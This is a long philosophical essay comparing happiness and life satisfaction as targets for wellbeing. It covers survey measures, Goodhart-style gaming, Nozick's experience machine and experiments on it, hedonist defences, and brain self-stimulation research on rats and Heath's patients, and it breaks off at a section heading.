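# Happiness and satisfaction as targets for wellbeing, and whether gaming them defeats itself

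## What do happiness and satisfaction mean, and what is the argument for preferring satisfaction?

When people ask how well someone's life is going, they may have in mind happiness or life satisfaction, among other things. Happiness is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is from hour to hour. Life satisfaction is the person's own judgement of their life as a whole. Philosophers have long argued over which of the two, if either, makes a life good for the person living it, and psychologists and economists run surveys on both. Anyone trying to make people better off, including engineers who choose goals for AI systems, also has to decide which to aim at. One argument for aiming at satisfaction is that it is harder to fake.

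People use "happiness" and "satisfaction" loosely. For example, Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, points out that the World Happiness Report is misnamed because it ranks countries by life satisfaction. Plant uses Jeremy Bentham's stricter definition of *happiness* as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. *Life satisfaction*, or just "satisfaction", is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. *Wellbeing* is whatever is ultimately good for a person. Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in happiness.

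How people feel can differ from how they judge their lives, and Plant quotes two examples from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. People in a small town may lead pleasant lives in good spirits and still be dissatisfied, because they long for the fast life of the city. A philosopher may be low in mood most of the time ("dysthymic" is Haybron's word) and still be satisfied, because he thinks his work is worthwhile and cares about that more than about pleasure. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood describes a woman with a high-powered career who judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, but who spends her days anxious, annoyed and exhausted. Heathwood thinks it fairly clear that she is not happy, but how well off she is seems a harder question. He turns it into a choice between a policy that improves people's days without changing how they judge their lives and one that improves only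 their judgement, and he does not say which to pick.

*Desire satisfaction* is different from life satisfaction. Philosophers call a desire satisfied when the world is as the person wants it, whether or not the person knows this or feels anything about it. The philosopher Wayne Sumner, whose work Plant discusses, imagines someone who is satisfied with life because they don't know about their partner's affairs. Their life satisfaction is high, but their desire for a faithful partner is unsatisfied. Conversely, a mother who has lost touch with her son may want him to be doing well, and her desire is satisfied if he is, even if she never finds out. Plant argues that the two notions are closer than they look, since the only way to judge a whole life is to compare it with how one wants it to go. That may well be right about the theories, but the deceived person still believes they have a faithful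 partner when they don't.

### How researchers measure them

The most direct measure of happiness is experience sampling. Researchers prompt people at random times of day to rate how they feel at the time, then combine the ratings themselves. In *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, Kahneman, Krueger, Schkade and colleagues (2004) offered a substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists twelve items, four positive and eight negative, each rated on a seven-point scale starting at 0 for "not at all". The team tried the method on 909 employed women and got answers that corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling.

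National surveys need something shorter. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a set of ready-made questions from the club of mostly rich countries, includes items on how much of yesterday a person felt happy, calm or joyful, and how much of it worried, sad, angry, tired or stressed, each from 0 to 10. There is also one on smiling and laughing. The answers give a single number:

affect balance = average of the positive items − average of the negative items

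Someone who averages 7 on the positive items and 3 on the negative ones scores +4, on a scale from −10 to +10. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one person, so the OECD advises against using these questions with fewer than 2,000 respondents.

Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people about it directly. The OECD's question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD's notes for interviewers explain that the answer should be a considered judgement and not the mood of the moment. The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, avoids the word "satisfied". Respondents picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst possible at the bottom, and say which step they are on. The difference in wording matters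 a little, because the ladder measures how good people think their lives are. Haybron complains that to call a life satisfactory is only to call it good enough, and that someone might say so of a life he thinks is going badly.

Nobody can measure desire satisfaction this way, since it is partly a fact about the world outside the person's head. One would have to find out what people want and then check whether it has happened. Life satisfaction data, by contrast, are already widely collected. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting them in national household surveys, so a government that wanted a number to raise could easily find one.

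### Being good, indicating good, and being aimed at

Happiness and satisfaction might each play three roles. Each might be part of wellbeing, might indicate wellbeing without being part of it, or might be a target, meaning a quantity that someone acts to raise. Separating these roles helps because raising a number is not the same as making anyone better off.

Heathwood tests whether something is part of wellbeing itself by imagining it without its usual effects and asking whether it still does the person any good. Winning the lottery seems to do none if all the money goes immediately into a foolish investment, so winning is good only as a means. Other things are good to get only as signs. A negative medical test is welcome because it is a sign of health, but bribing the laboratory for one would not make a patient any healthier.

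What is good for a person can also differ from what the person aims at. In a comment on Yudkowsky's (2007) *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay on whether happiness is the only thing worth wanting, a reader who signs as Toby says that only happiness is good for him. He adds that he aims at other things and ends up happier than he would by aiming at happiness. These views are consistent, so the case for satisfaction as a target does not depend on the theory that wellbeing consists in satisfaction. Plant rejects that theory but still allows that people's evaluations of their lives may matter as indicators or causes of wellbeing.

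An indicator can stop being a good one once someone makes it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, daily steps are a fair indicator of how much a person exercises. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to customers who log 10,000 steps a day. Some customers walk more, while others clip the step counter to their dog. The count goes up in both cases, so the insurer can no longer use it to tell how much a customer exercises. The customers who use their dog are *gaming* the target, which means raising it without bringing about what it was meant to indicate.

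Happiness can also be gamed, by a drug or an electrode that produces pleasant feeling directly, whatever the person's life is like. This can be called "hedonic hacking". Yudkowsky's essay opens with an example. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them, because he wanted the discovery as well as the joy.

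### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument for satisfaction is short.

1. Happiness can be produced alone, without a good life.
2. Satisfaction has a complex cause in common with a good life, so producing satisfaction usually means producing that cause. (The shared-cause claim.)
3. People who know that their satisfaction was gamed stop being satisfied. (The awareness claim.)
4. So satisfaction is a more robust target than happiness.

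The argument draws on several sources. Its first premise is a standard philosophical objection to hedonism. The shared-cause claim draws on survey research into who is satisfied and why. The awareness claim draws on philosophical work about deception and a good deal of armchair psychology. The ideas of targets and gaming come from economics and AI research. In this argument, "a good life" means a life that is good for the person living it. Heathwood uses the phrase more broadly to include moral goodness, meaning and excellence, and nothing in the argument suggests that satisfaction would track those.

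Premise 1 requires hedonism to be false. Everyone can agree that a drug may produce pleasant feeling, but if hedonism is true, anyone who produces happiness alone has produced wellbeing and has gamed at most a questionnaire. The usual reason for rejecting hedonism is the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives a pleasant simulated life to anyone who plugs in.

The shared-cause claim is an empirical claim that conditions such as work, health, company and security together affect both how a life goes and how the person judges it. A rise in satisfaction is good evidence that the life has improved as long as those conditions caused the rise. The evidence fails if someone finds a direct lever, meaning a way to change the judgement that bypasses the conditions. The word "usually" in the premise therefore rests on an assumption that such levers are rare or hard to use.

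Daniel Kahneman, one of the inventors of the Day Reconstruction Method, gives the bet some support. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* describes his view that people build satisfaction over time by achieving goals and making the kind of life they admire, which sounds hard to do with a pill. But BusinessLIVE (2019) quotes him as saying that satisfaction depends largely on "social yardsticks", such as meeting expectations. A person can meet everybody's expectations and still be unhappy, as Heathwood's exhausted careerist perhaps is. So even satisfaction that nobody has gamed may have somewhat different causes from a good life.

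The awareness claim is meant to cover the levers that the shared-cause claim misses. The idea is that if someone finds an easy way to produce satisfaction, it will stop working once the satisfied person finds out. Feelings don't have this safeguard, since ibuprofen relieves a headache even in people who know they have taken it. A judgement is different because it is *about* something, and can be wrong about it. For this reason, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that a pill for the joy of achievement could work at all: "your mental tongue would probe for your accomplishment and find nothing". This is only a guess. Another reader in the same discussion mentions drugs that give people a sense of major discovery that goes away when the drug wears off. If the sense lasts until then, the drug has presumably also dulled their ability to check whether they discovered anything. Awareness would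 not undermine a lever that worked on satisfaction in this way while the dose lasted.

### Three senses of "robust"

The conclusion calls satisfaction "more robust", which could mean at least three things.

It could mean that satisfaction tracks how a life is going as a whole, rising when things get better and falling when they get worse. The OECD considers survey measures of this kind particularly well suited to capturing the combined effect of events in several areas of life. This sense is the best supported but also the weakest, because it describes how satisfaction behaves when nobody is trying to change the score, and the step counter tracked exercise well only until the discount was introduced.

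It could mean that satisfaction is hard to fake, so that the easiest way to raise it is to improve the person's life. A target needs that property, and tracking does not guarantee it. The score is easier to fake than the person's actual judgement of their life, since anyone can write down a 10. Scores can also change without anyone lying. The OECD tells survey designers not to put the satisfaction question straight after items on health or household finances, or after anything likely to stir up strong emotion, which implies that neighbouring questions can shift the answers.

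Or it could mean that satisfaction *survives full knowledge*, so that a person who learned everything about how they came to be satisfied would still be satisfied. The pleasure of a drug can survive full knowledge too, which is what makes it easy to game. So the argument works only if satisfaction that comes from a good life survives full knowledge and gamed satisfaction does not. In that case, a fully informed person's satisfaction is good evidence about their life even where satisfaction is easy to fake. Sumner builds a similar test into his account of wellbeing. On his view, as Plant explains it, people who would stop being satisfied if they had some further piece of information are not doing well.

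### Who does the gaming

How much the awareness claim matters depends on who is doing the gaming. People who game their own satisfaction know about it from the start. The customer with the dog has no illusions about his fitness, and if the claim is true, anyone who tried to trick themselves into feeling satisfied would see through the trick at once. They could avoid this by forgetting what they had done. Yudkowsky considers this option and says he would not enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill afterwards to forget that he had.

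Now suppose the maker of the step counter sets it to overcount, so that customers feel fit and keep paying. The customers don't know about the error, so they can't correct for it, and the only party who could tell them has a reason not to. When someone else does the gaming, the awareness claim covers only what *would* happen if the truth came out. Yudkowsky worries in particular about agents powerful enough to adjust people's lives without their knowledge, and he holds that the presence of such an agent makes an outcome worse even if nobody ever notices. Sumner addresses this case too, by requiring that a person's endorsement of their life be their own, formed without manipulation. But his conditions only determine when satisfaction should count, not whether people learn the truth, so the deceived partner in his example could stay satisfied for life.

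## Is happiness all that matters for wellbeing?

The argument for satisfaction needs a reason to reject hedonism, and since 1974 philosophers have mostly relied on one thought experiment.

### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a customer's brain so that the customer seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or doing anything else they like. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While in the tank, they think everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In Nozick's 1989 version, the customer enters for life and forgets having done so, and the question is whether this would be the best possible life, or at least tie for best.

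Nozick expected readers to refuse. Laid out in steps, his argument runs:

1. If only experience matters to wellbeing, a life in the machine is the best life a person can have.
2. Most people, thinking about their own good, would not plug in.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to how well their lives go.
4. So hedonism is false.

Step 1 is hard to deny. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) points out that a real life could in theory be just as pleasant, but that the machine is much more dependable. Step 2 is a prediction about people, which Nozick did not test. Step 3 is the weakest, because people may refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with wellbeing. The argument would still be worse without it, because wanting something does not show that it is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience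 Machine* makes the comparison with wealth, which most people want.

Nozick's own explanation is that people want to do things, not only experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, they want contact with something deeper than a world other people have made up. He then imagines other machines that would meet some of these wants. A transformation machine would first make the customer brave or kind, and a result machine would produce whatever effects the customer would have had on the world. He thinks people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

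The 1989 version also contains an argument that doesn't rely on the experience machine. Nozick compares two lives with the same total happiness, one in which happiness rises over the years and one in which it falls. He thinks most people would choose the rising one, and would even give up some happiness to get it. The totals already include the pleasure of having things to look forward to, so a hedonist can't use that pleasure to explain the preference. If Nozick is right about the preference, people care about whether happiness rises or falls over a life, as well as how much of it there is. Someone judging their life as a whole can take that direction into account.

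This is a point in favour of satisfaction, but the experience machine is just as awkward for the view that wellbeing *consists* in satisfaction. As Hawkins notes, if the example works, it works against every theory on which only mental states matter, and the operators could presumably make a customer judge their life to be a 10 out of 10. Sumner's theory avoids the problem only because it requires the satisfied person to be properly informed. Desire theories may be in trouble too. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual view that they are safe, and one reason for doubt is that some people do want to plug in. A desire theorist seems to have to say that those people would be better off in the machine. Rejecting hedonism therefore doesn't make satisfaction more plausible as a theory of wellbeing. It helps satisfaction only as a target, and only if a whole-life judgement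 is harder to produce with real brain stimulation than a pleasant feeling is.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky argues that for happiness to be the only thing worth wanting, it would have to be the only consequence that counts in any choice. He thinks this is a tough standard to meet. Showing that people usually do what makes them happy is not enough, because a consequence of an action need not be the reason for it. For example, someone with a headache might take an ibuprofen while writing a blog post. Less pain is one consequence, but it need not be the only one or the main reason for taking the pill. Even if happiness were the most important consequence of every choice, something else could still matter a little.

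Yudkowsky thinks art and science have value only if someone is there to enjoy them. He sees no value, as an end, in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures no one ever sees. He also thinks a discovery has its full value only when someone really makes it and takes joy in it, so the discovery pill, which gives the joy without the discovery, can't provide that full value.

One reader replied that if Yudkowsky values something, "it must make him happy to value that", so happiness is the final reason by definition. This definition fits any choice, including refusing to enter the machine. But "happiness" then no longer means pleasant experience, so critics of hedonism have no reason to object.

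A more serious limitation is that the essay describes what Yudkowsky values and where he wants to steer the future, and people can value things that do them no good. A hedonist about wellbeing could accept the whole essay and say that art and freedom are worth having for reasons other than benefiting the person who has them. The essay also rests on one man's reactions, so evidence about other people's reactions has to come from asking them.

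### What people say about the machine

For a long time, philosophers mainly asked each other and their students whether they would plug into Nozick's 1974 experience machine. Weijers (2013) put the question more carefully in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. Only 16% of 79 people said they would plug in, so step 2 holds for the original case. But many of the reasons people gave for refusing are hard to read as evidence that they value reality itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. About 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told readers to ignore.

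The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the experience machine case in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard wrote versions that differed in what real life was like, and gave each to 24 students. When real life was a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people dislike leaving the life they know, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

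These numbers are small. If half of a sample of 24 people give an answer, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Reversing the case also doesn't remove the bias, since it now favours the machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) suggests that anyone who unplugs loses all the relationships they thought they had.

Weijers tried to balance the bias instead. His participants advised a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. About 55% of the 82 participants said the machine was best for Boris himself.

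That is roughly 40 percentage points more than in the original case. Weijers had argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. His later breakdown of the 40 points gives the bias a smaller role. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality, which weakens status quo bias, for the other 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, so it could account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

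In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that Boris would also be far happier in the machine. People who care about reality might still advise him to give up reality for that much pleasure, just as they might advise someone in constant torment to plug in. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that both lives were equally happy, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

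Rowland offered no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist should give, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because people who saw no difference would presumably have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that they would have ticked a third box.

The freebie problem, as Buscicchi (2021) calls it in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, is harder to solve. Suppose that someone is 99% sure that only happiness matters. If two lives are equally happy but only one is real, the remaining 1% of doubt is reason enough to choose the real one, because that choice gives up no happiness. Most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself, so they were probably not hedging in this way. But the experiment cannot measure how much it matters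 to them.

In a 2018 study, Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of people would accept Nozick's experience machine, while 53% would accept a more familiar "experience pill". The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, so taking it is a different choice from entering the machine. That choice may be more relevant here, because hedonic hacking usually changes people's feelings while leaving their jobs, marriages and debts as they were. Some of those who would take the pill may have expected to go on living well and simply enjoy it more, so their answer doesn't show that they think feeling good is enough.

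Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found little sign that philosophers handle the thought experiment better than laypeople, even though they are used to strange cases. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had ignored some of the rules or added details of their own. One philosopher could not "ignore my husband and son". The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's across versions of the case.

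In a more recent online survey, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should permanently enter a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life and would never go wrong, and 42% thought they should. The share was 68% among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Much of people's attachment to reality seems to have been to their family and friends. This might be awkward for hedonists, since both machines supplied improved copies of those people, yet a majority declined while the real ones were still outside. However, life outside would also be less pleasant without family and friends, which could explain the higher share too, and the survey does not separate the two explanations.

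De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, has since added risk aversion to the list of biases. He also points out that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. But Second Life users meet each other there, so they give up less than users of Nozick's experience machine, who are each alone in the illusion.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reject both step 2 and step 3 because of the experiments, and Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists as claiming that no widespread intuition counts against them. The results seem to support a weaker conclusion. Nearly everyone prefers reality when choosing it wouldn't make them less happy, and around half will give it up for a much happier life. The simplest reading is that most people give reality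 some weight, though less than Nozick supposed. If hedonism is true, reality should have no weight at all. The experience machine is therefore still decent evidence against hedonism, but it no longer looks like a refutation.

### How hedonists reply

Even the surviving intuition against plugging in may not be about wellbeing, since people want many things besides their own wellbeing. Hawkins, for example, would refuse because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. She is not a hedonist, but she thinks a hedonist can fairly make this point. Nozick answers that we desire connection to reality because it is important whether or not we desire it. That may be true, but he is assuming the claim he was trying to show.

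Weijers and Rowland both asked what would be best for Boris himself and told participants to ignore his family, which should help keep moral judgement out of their answers. But participants may not have managed to ignore his family. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement influences people even when the two lives are equally pleasant, because a real life does some good to others and a life in a tank does none.

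The fullest defence is *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), by the philosopher Roger Crisp. Crisp compares two lives instead of asking whether anyone would plug in. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, chooses her own path and enjoys all of it. Q spends her whole life in a machine that replays P's experiences. If hedonism is true, they are equally well off. Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this, and he tries to explain their reaction without giving up hedonism.

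His main explanation is that valuing achievement and truth for their own sake is a good way to be happy. Both are enjoyable, and people who chase pleasure directly are said to get less of it. A hedonist can therefore recommend caring about achievement, much as someone who judges actions by their results can recommend a firm rule against lying. Caring about achievement then becomes second nature, so it still feels right even in a case like Q's, where it would do her no good. This explanation is respectable, and it predicts the intuition people have. But the view that achievement really is good for people predicts the same intuition, so comparing P and Q cannot decide between them.

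Crisp also tries to debunk the value of achievement by explaining how people came to believe in it. He argues that early humans probably rewarded successful hunters with food and status, so their descendants learned to prize success. He concedes that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions, since everyone everywhere has sought pleasure and avoided pain. This difference seems slight, because evolution would have made animals seek pleasure whether or not pleasure was the only thing good for them.

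Crisp also argues that accomplishments can seem less valuable from a wider perspective. Writing *War and Peace* seems a small thing beside creating a universe, and doing physics at Einstein's level might not seem so valuable if everyone were as clever as he was. Enjoyment does not seem less valuable in the same way. Crisp adds that if nobody has free will, it is unclear why Q is any less autonomous than P.

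Crisp's best argument uses a third life, that of R, who does everything that P does but without any enjoyment or suffering. She writes the novel and makes the discoveries, perhaps out of duty. Crisp doubts that such a life is worth anything to R. Many people will agree, but it does not follow that only enjoyment counts. Yudkowsky thinks full value needs both the discovery and the joy, so his view also implies that R is missing something important. Crisp rejects mixed views like this because he thinks that if appreciating a novel can add to wellbeing alongside enjoyment, it ought to be able to add something alone. That is not obvious, because some things are valuable only in combination. Crisp relies on this himself when he defines pleasure as an experience that someone wants for the way it feels, since neither the experience nor the wanting has to be good without the other.

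Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be born that can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, whose mild pleasure resembles floating drunk in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. He argues that no amount of the oyster's pleasure need make up for the loss of Haydn's, just as no amount of lemonade need give a reader as much enjoyment as *Pride and Prejudice*. But he openly accepts that the oyster's life could be better for the soul if an angel first altered the soul's desires, so that it longed for that life and kept wanting it intensely throughout. Most people would say that the angel had gamed the soul's happiness by changing the soul, but a hedonist has no grounds to object.

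Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view, and he has probably shown that much. He also doubts that life satisfaction could be good for anyone unless it feels good, so he opposes the satisfaction theory too.

### Choosing between happiness and other things

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues asked people which of two realistic options they would choose and which they expected would make them happier. One pair was a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that pays $140,000 but allows only six. People usually said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. When they did not, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices.

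Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between whole lives, such as one high in happiness but low in income and another with the reverse. Most people chose the happier life. The main exception was health, which many people chose over happiness. Some of them may not have believed that a person in poor health could be happy, just as some of Nozick's readers did not believe that his machine would work.

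Both surveys fit the experiments with the machine fairly well, in that happiness counts for a great deal and other things count too. But the hedonist's reply applies here as well. A parent who gives up some happiness for the family isn't necessarily mistaken about their own wellbeing, because they may just care about someone else's.

Kahneman came to a stronger conclusion after more than two decades of research on happiness. He told an interviewer he had become convinced that "people don't want to be happy", if happiness means what they experience here and now. He said they want to be satisfied with their lives, which he connected with memory and the story people tell about themselves. The surveys suggest that "don't want" is too strong, since most respondents chose the happier option.

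After this change of mind, Kahneman still thought happiness mattered, calling it "an asset that I think is important but most people aren't interested in". His claim was about what people want, and a hedonist can answer that they want the wrong thing. He also thought that reducing suffering was a safer aim for society than promoting happiness, because hardly anyone disputes it. That aim still concerns how life feels, since a creature can suffer without having any opinion of its life.

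### Those who cannot judge their lives

Plant objects that if wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, nothing can make a being better or worse off unless it can judge how its life as a whole is going. In his example, you are cold in winter and set fire to your dog, Fido. Fido howls and is plainly suffering, but dogs cannot make such judgements, so the theory implies that he is no worse off. It has the same implication for infants and some people with cognitive disabilities. Plant calls this the Too Few Subjects objection. Hedonism avoids it by counting Fido's pain as bad for him.

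Sumner, who defends a satisfaction theory, says that every creature capable of pleasure and pain has a welfare. Plant replies that Sumner's theory does not support this claim. A dog can dislike part of its life, but to evaluate the whole, it would need a sense of itself over time and some standard for how it wants its life to go, and would then have to weigh up everything in it. Plant suggests mirror self-recognition as a rough test of the first requirement. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed, but giant pandas, sea lions and several primate species have failed. Passing hardly proves that an elephant evaluates its life, but it is hard to believe that every creature that can suffer does so.

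A dog able to judge his own life would be a different creature from Fido, with a different point of view. A defender of the satisfaction theory could still appeal to how Fido would judge his life if he were able to, but this would give up the theory's attraction, which was that each individual's own view settles the matter. Plant adds that if hypothetical judges are allowed, we may as well ask how satisfied Mount Everest would be with its climbers.

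Combining the theories is more tempting. Happiness would count for every creature that can feel, and satisfaction would also count for those that can judge their lives. Plant objects that this gives up the principle behind the satisfaction theory, because happiness would then be good for people whether or not they thought so. He is sympathetic to hedonism and suggests adopting it instead. His objection doesn't affect someone who never held that principle, but they would still have to accept that a satisfaction score leaves out part of wellbeing, even in adults.

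The last option is to accept that dogs and babies have no wellbeing. Plant grants that hedonist arguments once overturned common opinion in animals' favour. But he thinks a theory would need strong independent support to justify a conclusion like this, and that the satisfaction theory lacks it, partly because it implies that people can raise their wellbeing just by changing their minds.

A government could accept Plant's objection and still use satisfaction as a target for adults, who can say how satisfied they are with their lives. But an official who cared only about life satisfaction would have no reason to relieve a baby's colic unless it also affected the parents.

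## Can pleasure be produced directly, and does it leave people satisfied?

Nozick's machine is imaginary, but since the 1950s researchers have put electrodes into the brains of rats and a few people and let them turn on the current themselves. These experiments are the closest real cases to hedonic hacking. They suggest an electrode can produce pleasant feelings, though less often than the famous cases imply. There is much less evidence on whether the people who had these feelings were satisfied.

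### Rats that pressed a pedal

The psychologist James Olds discovered partly by luck that electrical stimulation of the brain can act as a reward. In 1953 he was giving a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that shocks to this and several other regions acted as a reward.

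Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a box in which a rat could shock its own brain by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When it sent current to a rewarding site, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 times with the electrode in one part of the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach another pedal, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours and were running for food.

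Stimulation was less compelling at some sites. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as they physically could. But one rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, seems to have had enough after 1,000 presses, since it pressed that many times whether it had the pedal for an hour a day or all day.

Olds called such sites pleasure centres, but he had measured how hard a rat would work for the current, and a rat cannot report whether it enjoys it. In his last publication, in 1977, he left open whether pleasure was what the sites had in common.

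### Heath's patients

People can describe how brain stimulation feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, had seen it give pleasure to patients with schizophrenia before Olds and Milner's discovery. Baumeister (2006), in *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure*, thinks Heath missed the importance of this partly because he had fixed ideas about what causes schizophrenia. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes how some of his later patients, nearly catatonic with despair, began to smile, talk and even giggle under stimulation. Their symptoms came back when the current stopped, so Heath gave a few of them buttons to stimulate themselves.

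The best-known case is a suicidally depressed man of 24 whom Heath called B-19. He pressed a button to stimulate his brain about 1,500 times in one three-hour session, and protested vigorously when it ended. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say that he reported pleasure and euphoria and that they also saw this in his behaviour.

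Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that the stimulation felt good to B-19, since Heath never quoted him as saying so. It made B-19 want to press the button again and want sex more, whereas one might expect an intense sexual pleasure to replace sex. Berridge may be too sceptical, since Moan and Heath do claim that the patient himself reported pleasure. But as their title suggests, they were also using the current to try to change B-19's sexual orientation, so he was describing his feelings to people who badly wanted the treatment to work. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, notes that accounts of Heath's work were nearly all admiring for almost twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

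Heath himself had found that frequent button-pressing is not reliable evidence of pleasure. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) reported on two patients who stimulated some brain regions at a high rate for other reasons.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge explains such cases by separating what he calls *wanting*, the pull that makes a person or animal go after something, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together.

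Rats can't rate their pleasure, so Berridge watches their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and they lick more when they are hungry. He measures wanting by how hard they work for food and how much they eat. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, where many of the classic pedal-pressing sites are. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but the current didn't seem to make food taste better. They licked their lips no more than before at something sweet, and if anything they gaped more.

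Wanting and liking also depend on different brain chemicals. Rats with only about 1% of their normal dopamine like sugar as much as ever. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, cites experiments in which mice with extra dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of liking it. Liking depends more on opioids, the brain's own relatives of morphine. Researchers can double a rat's liking for sugar by injecting an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in its nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Extra dopamine in the same spot makes the rat want food more but not like it more.

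The evidence in people is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that the drug L-DOPA, which produces surges of dopamine, does not raise people's ratings of pleasure, but the size of the surge predicts how much they want to take more of a drug. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and found that they took less pleasure in erotic pictures. Naloxone reduced brain activity when the reward arrived but not while people waited for it.

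So a rat that presses a pedal 2,000 times an hour wants the current, but may not like it. If we inferred happiness from choices, we would have to count Olds's rats among the happiest animals ever. Scott Alexander's *Are wireheads happy?* applies this to *wireheading*, which means driving one's own reward system directly instead of earning the reward. Someone who found a black-market brain surgeon to do this might end up no happier but desperate to keep the device switched on, so wireheading could fail even as a way to get pleasure. Alexander also gives an example of liking without wanting. He loved every moment of writing a novel, but could not get himself to sit down to it and never finished the second chapter.

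Muehlhauser concludes from this research that people desire more than pleasure. That is true if "desire" means wanting in Berridge's sense, but people can want something in that sense without thinking it worth having, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes they didn't. The research therefore does little to show that satisfaction is a better target than happiness. One of Muehlhauser's readers replied that a properly designed machine would stimulate both wanting and liking. This seems right, and Berridge does not rule out that some electrodes cause real pleasure, though he thinks most of the published cases don't sound very pleasant.

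### One patient who asked for less and one who asked for more

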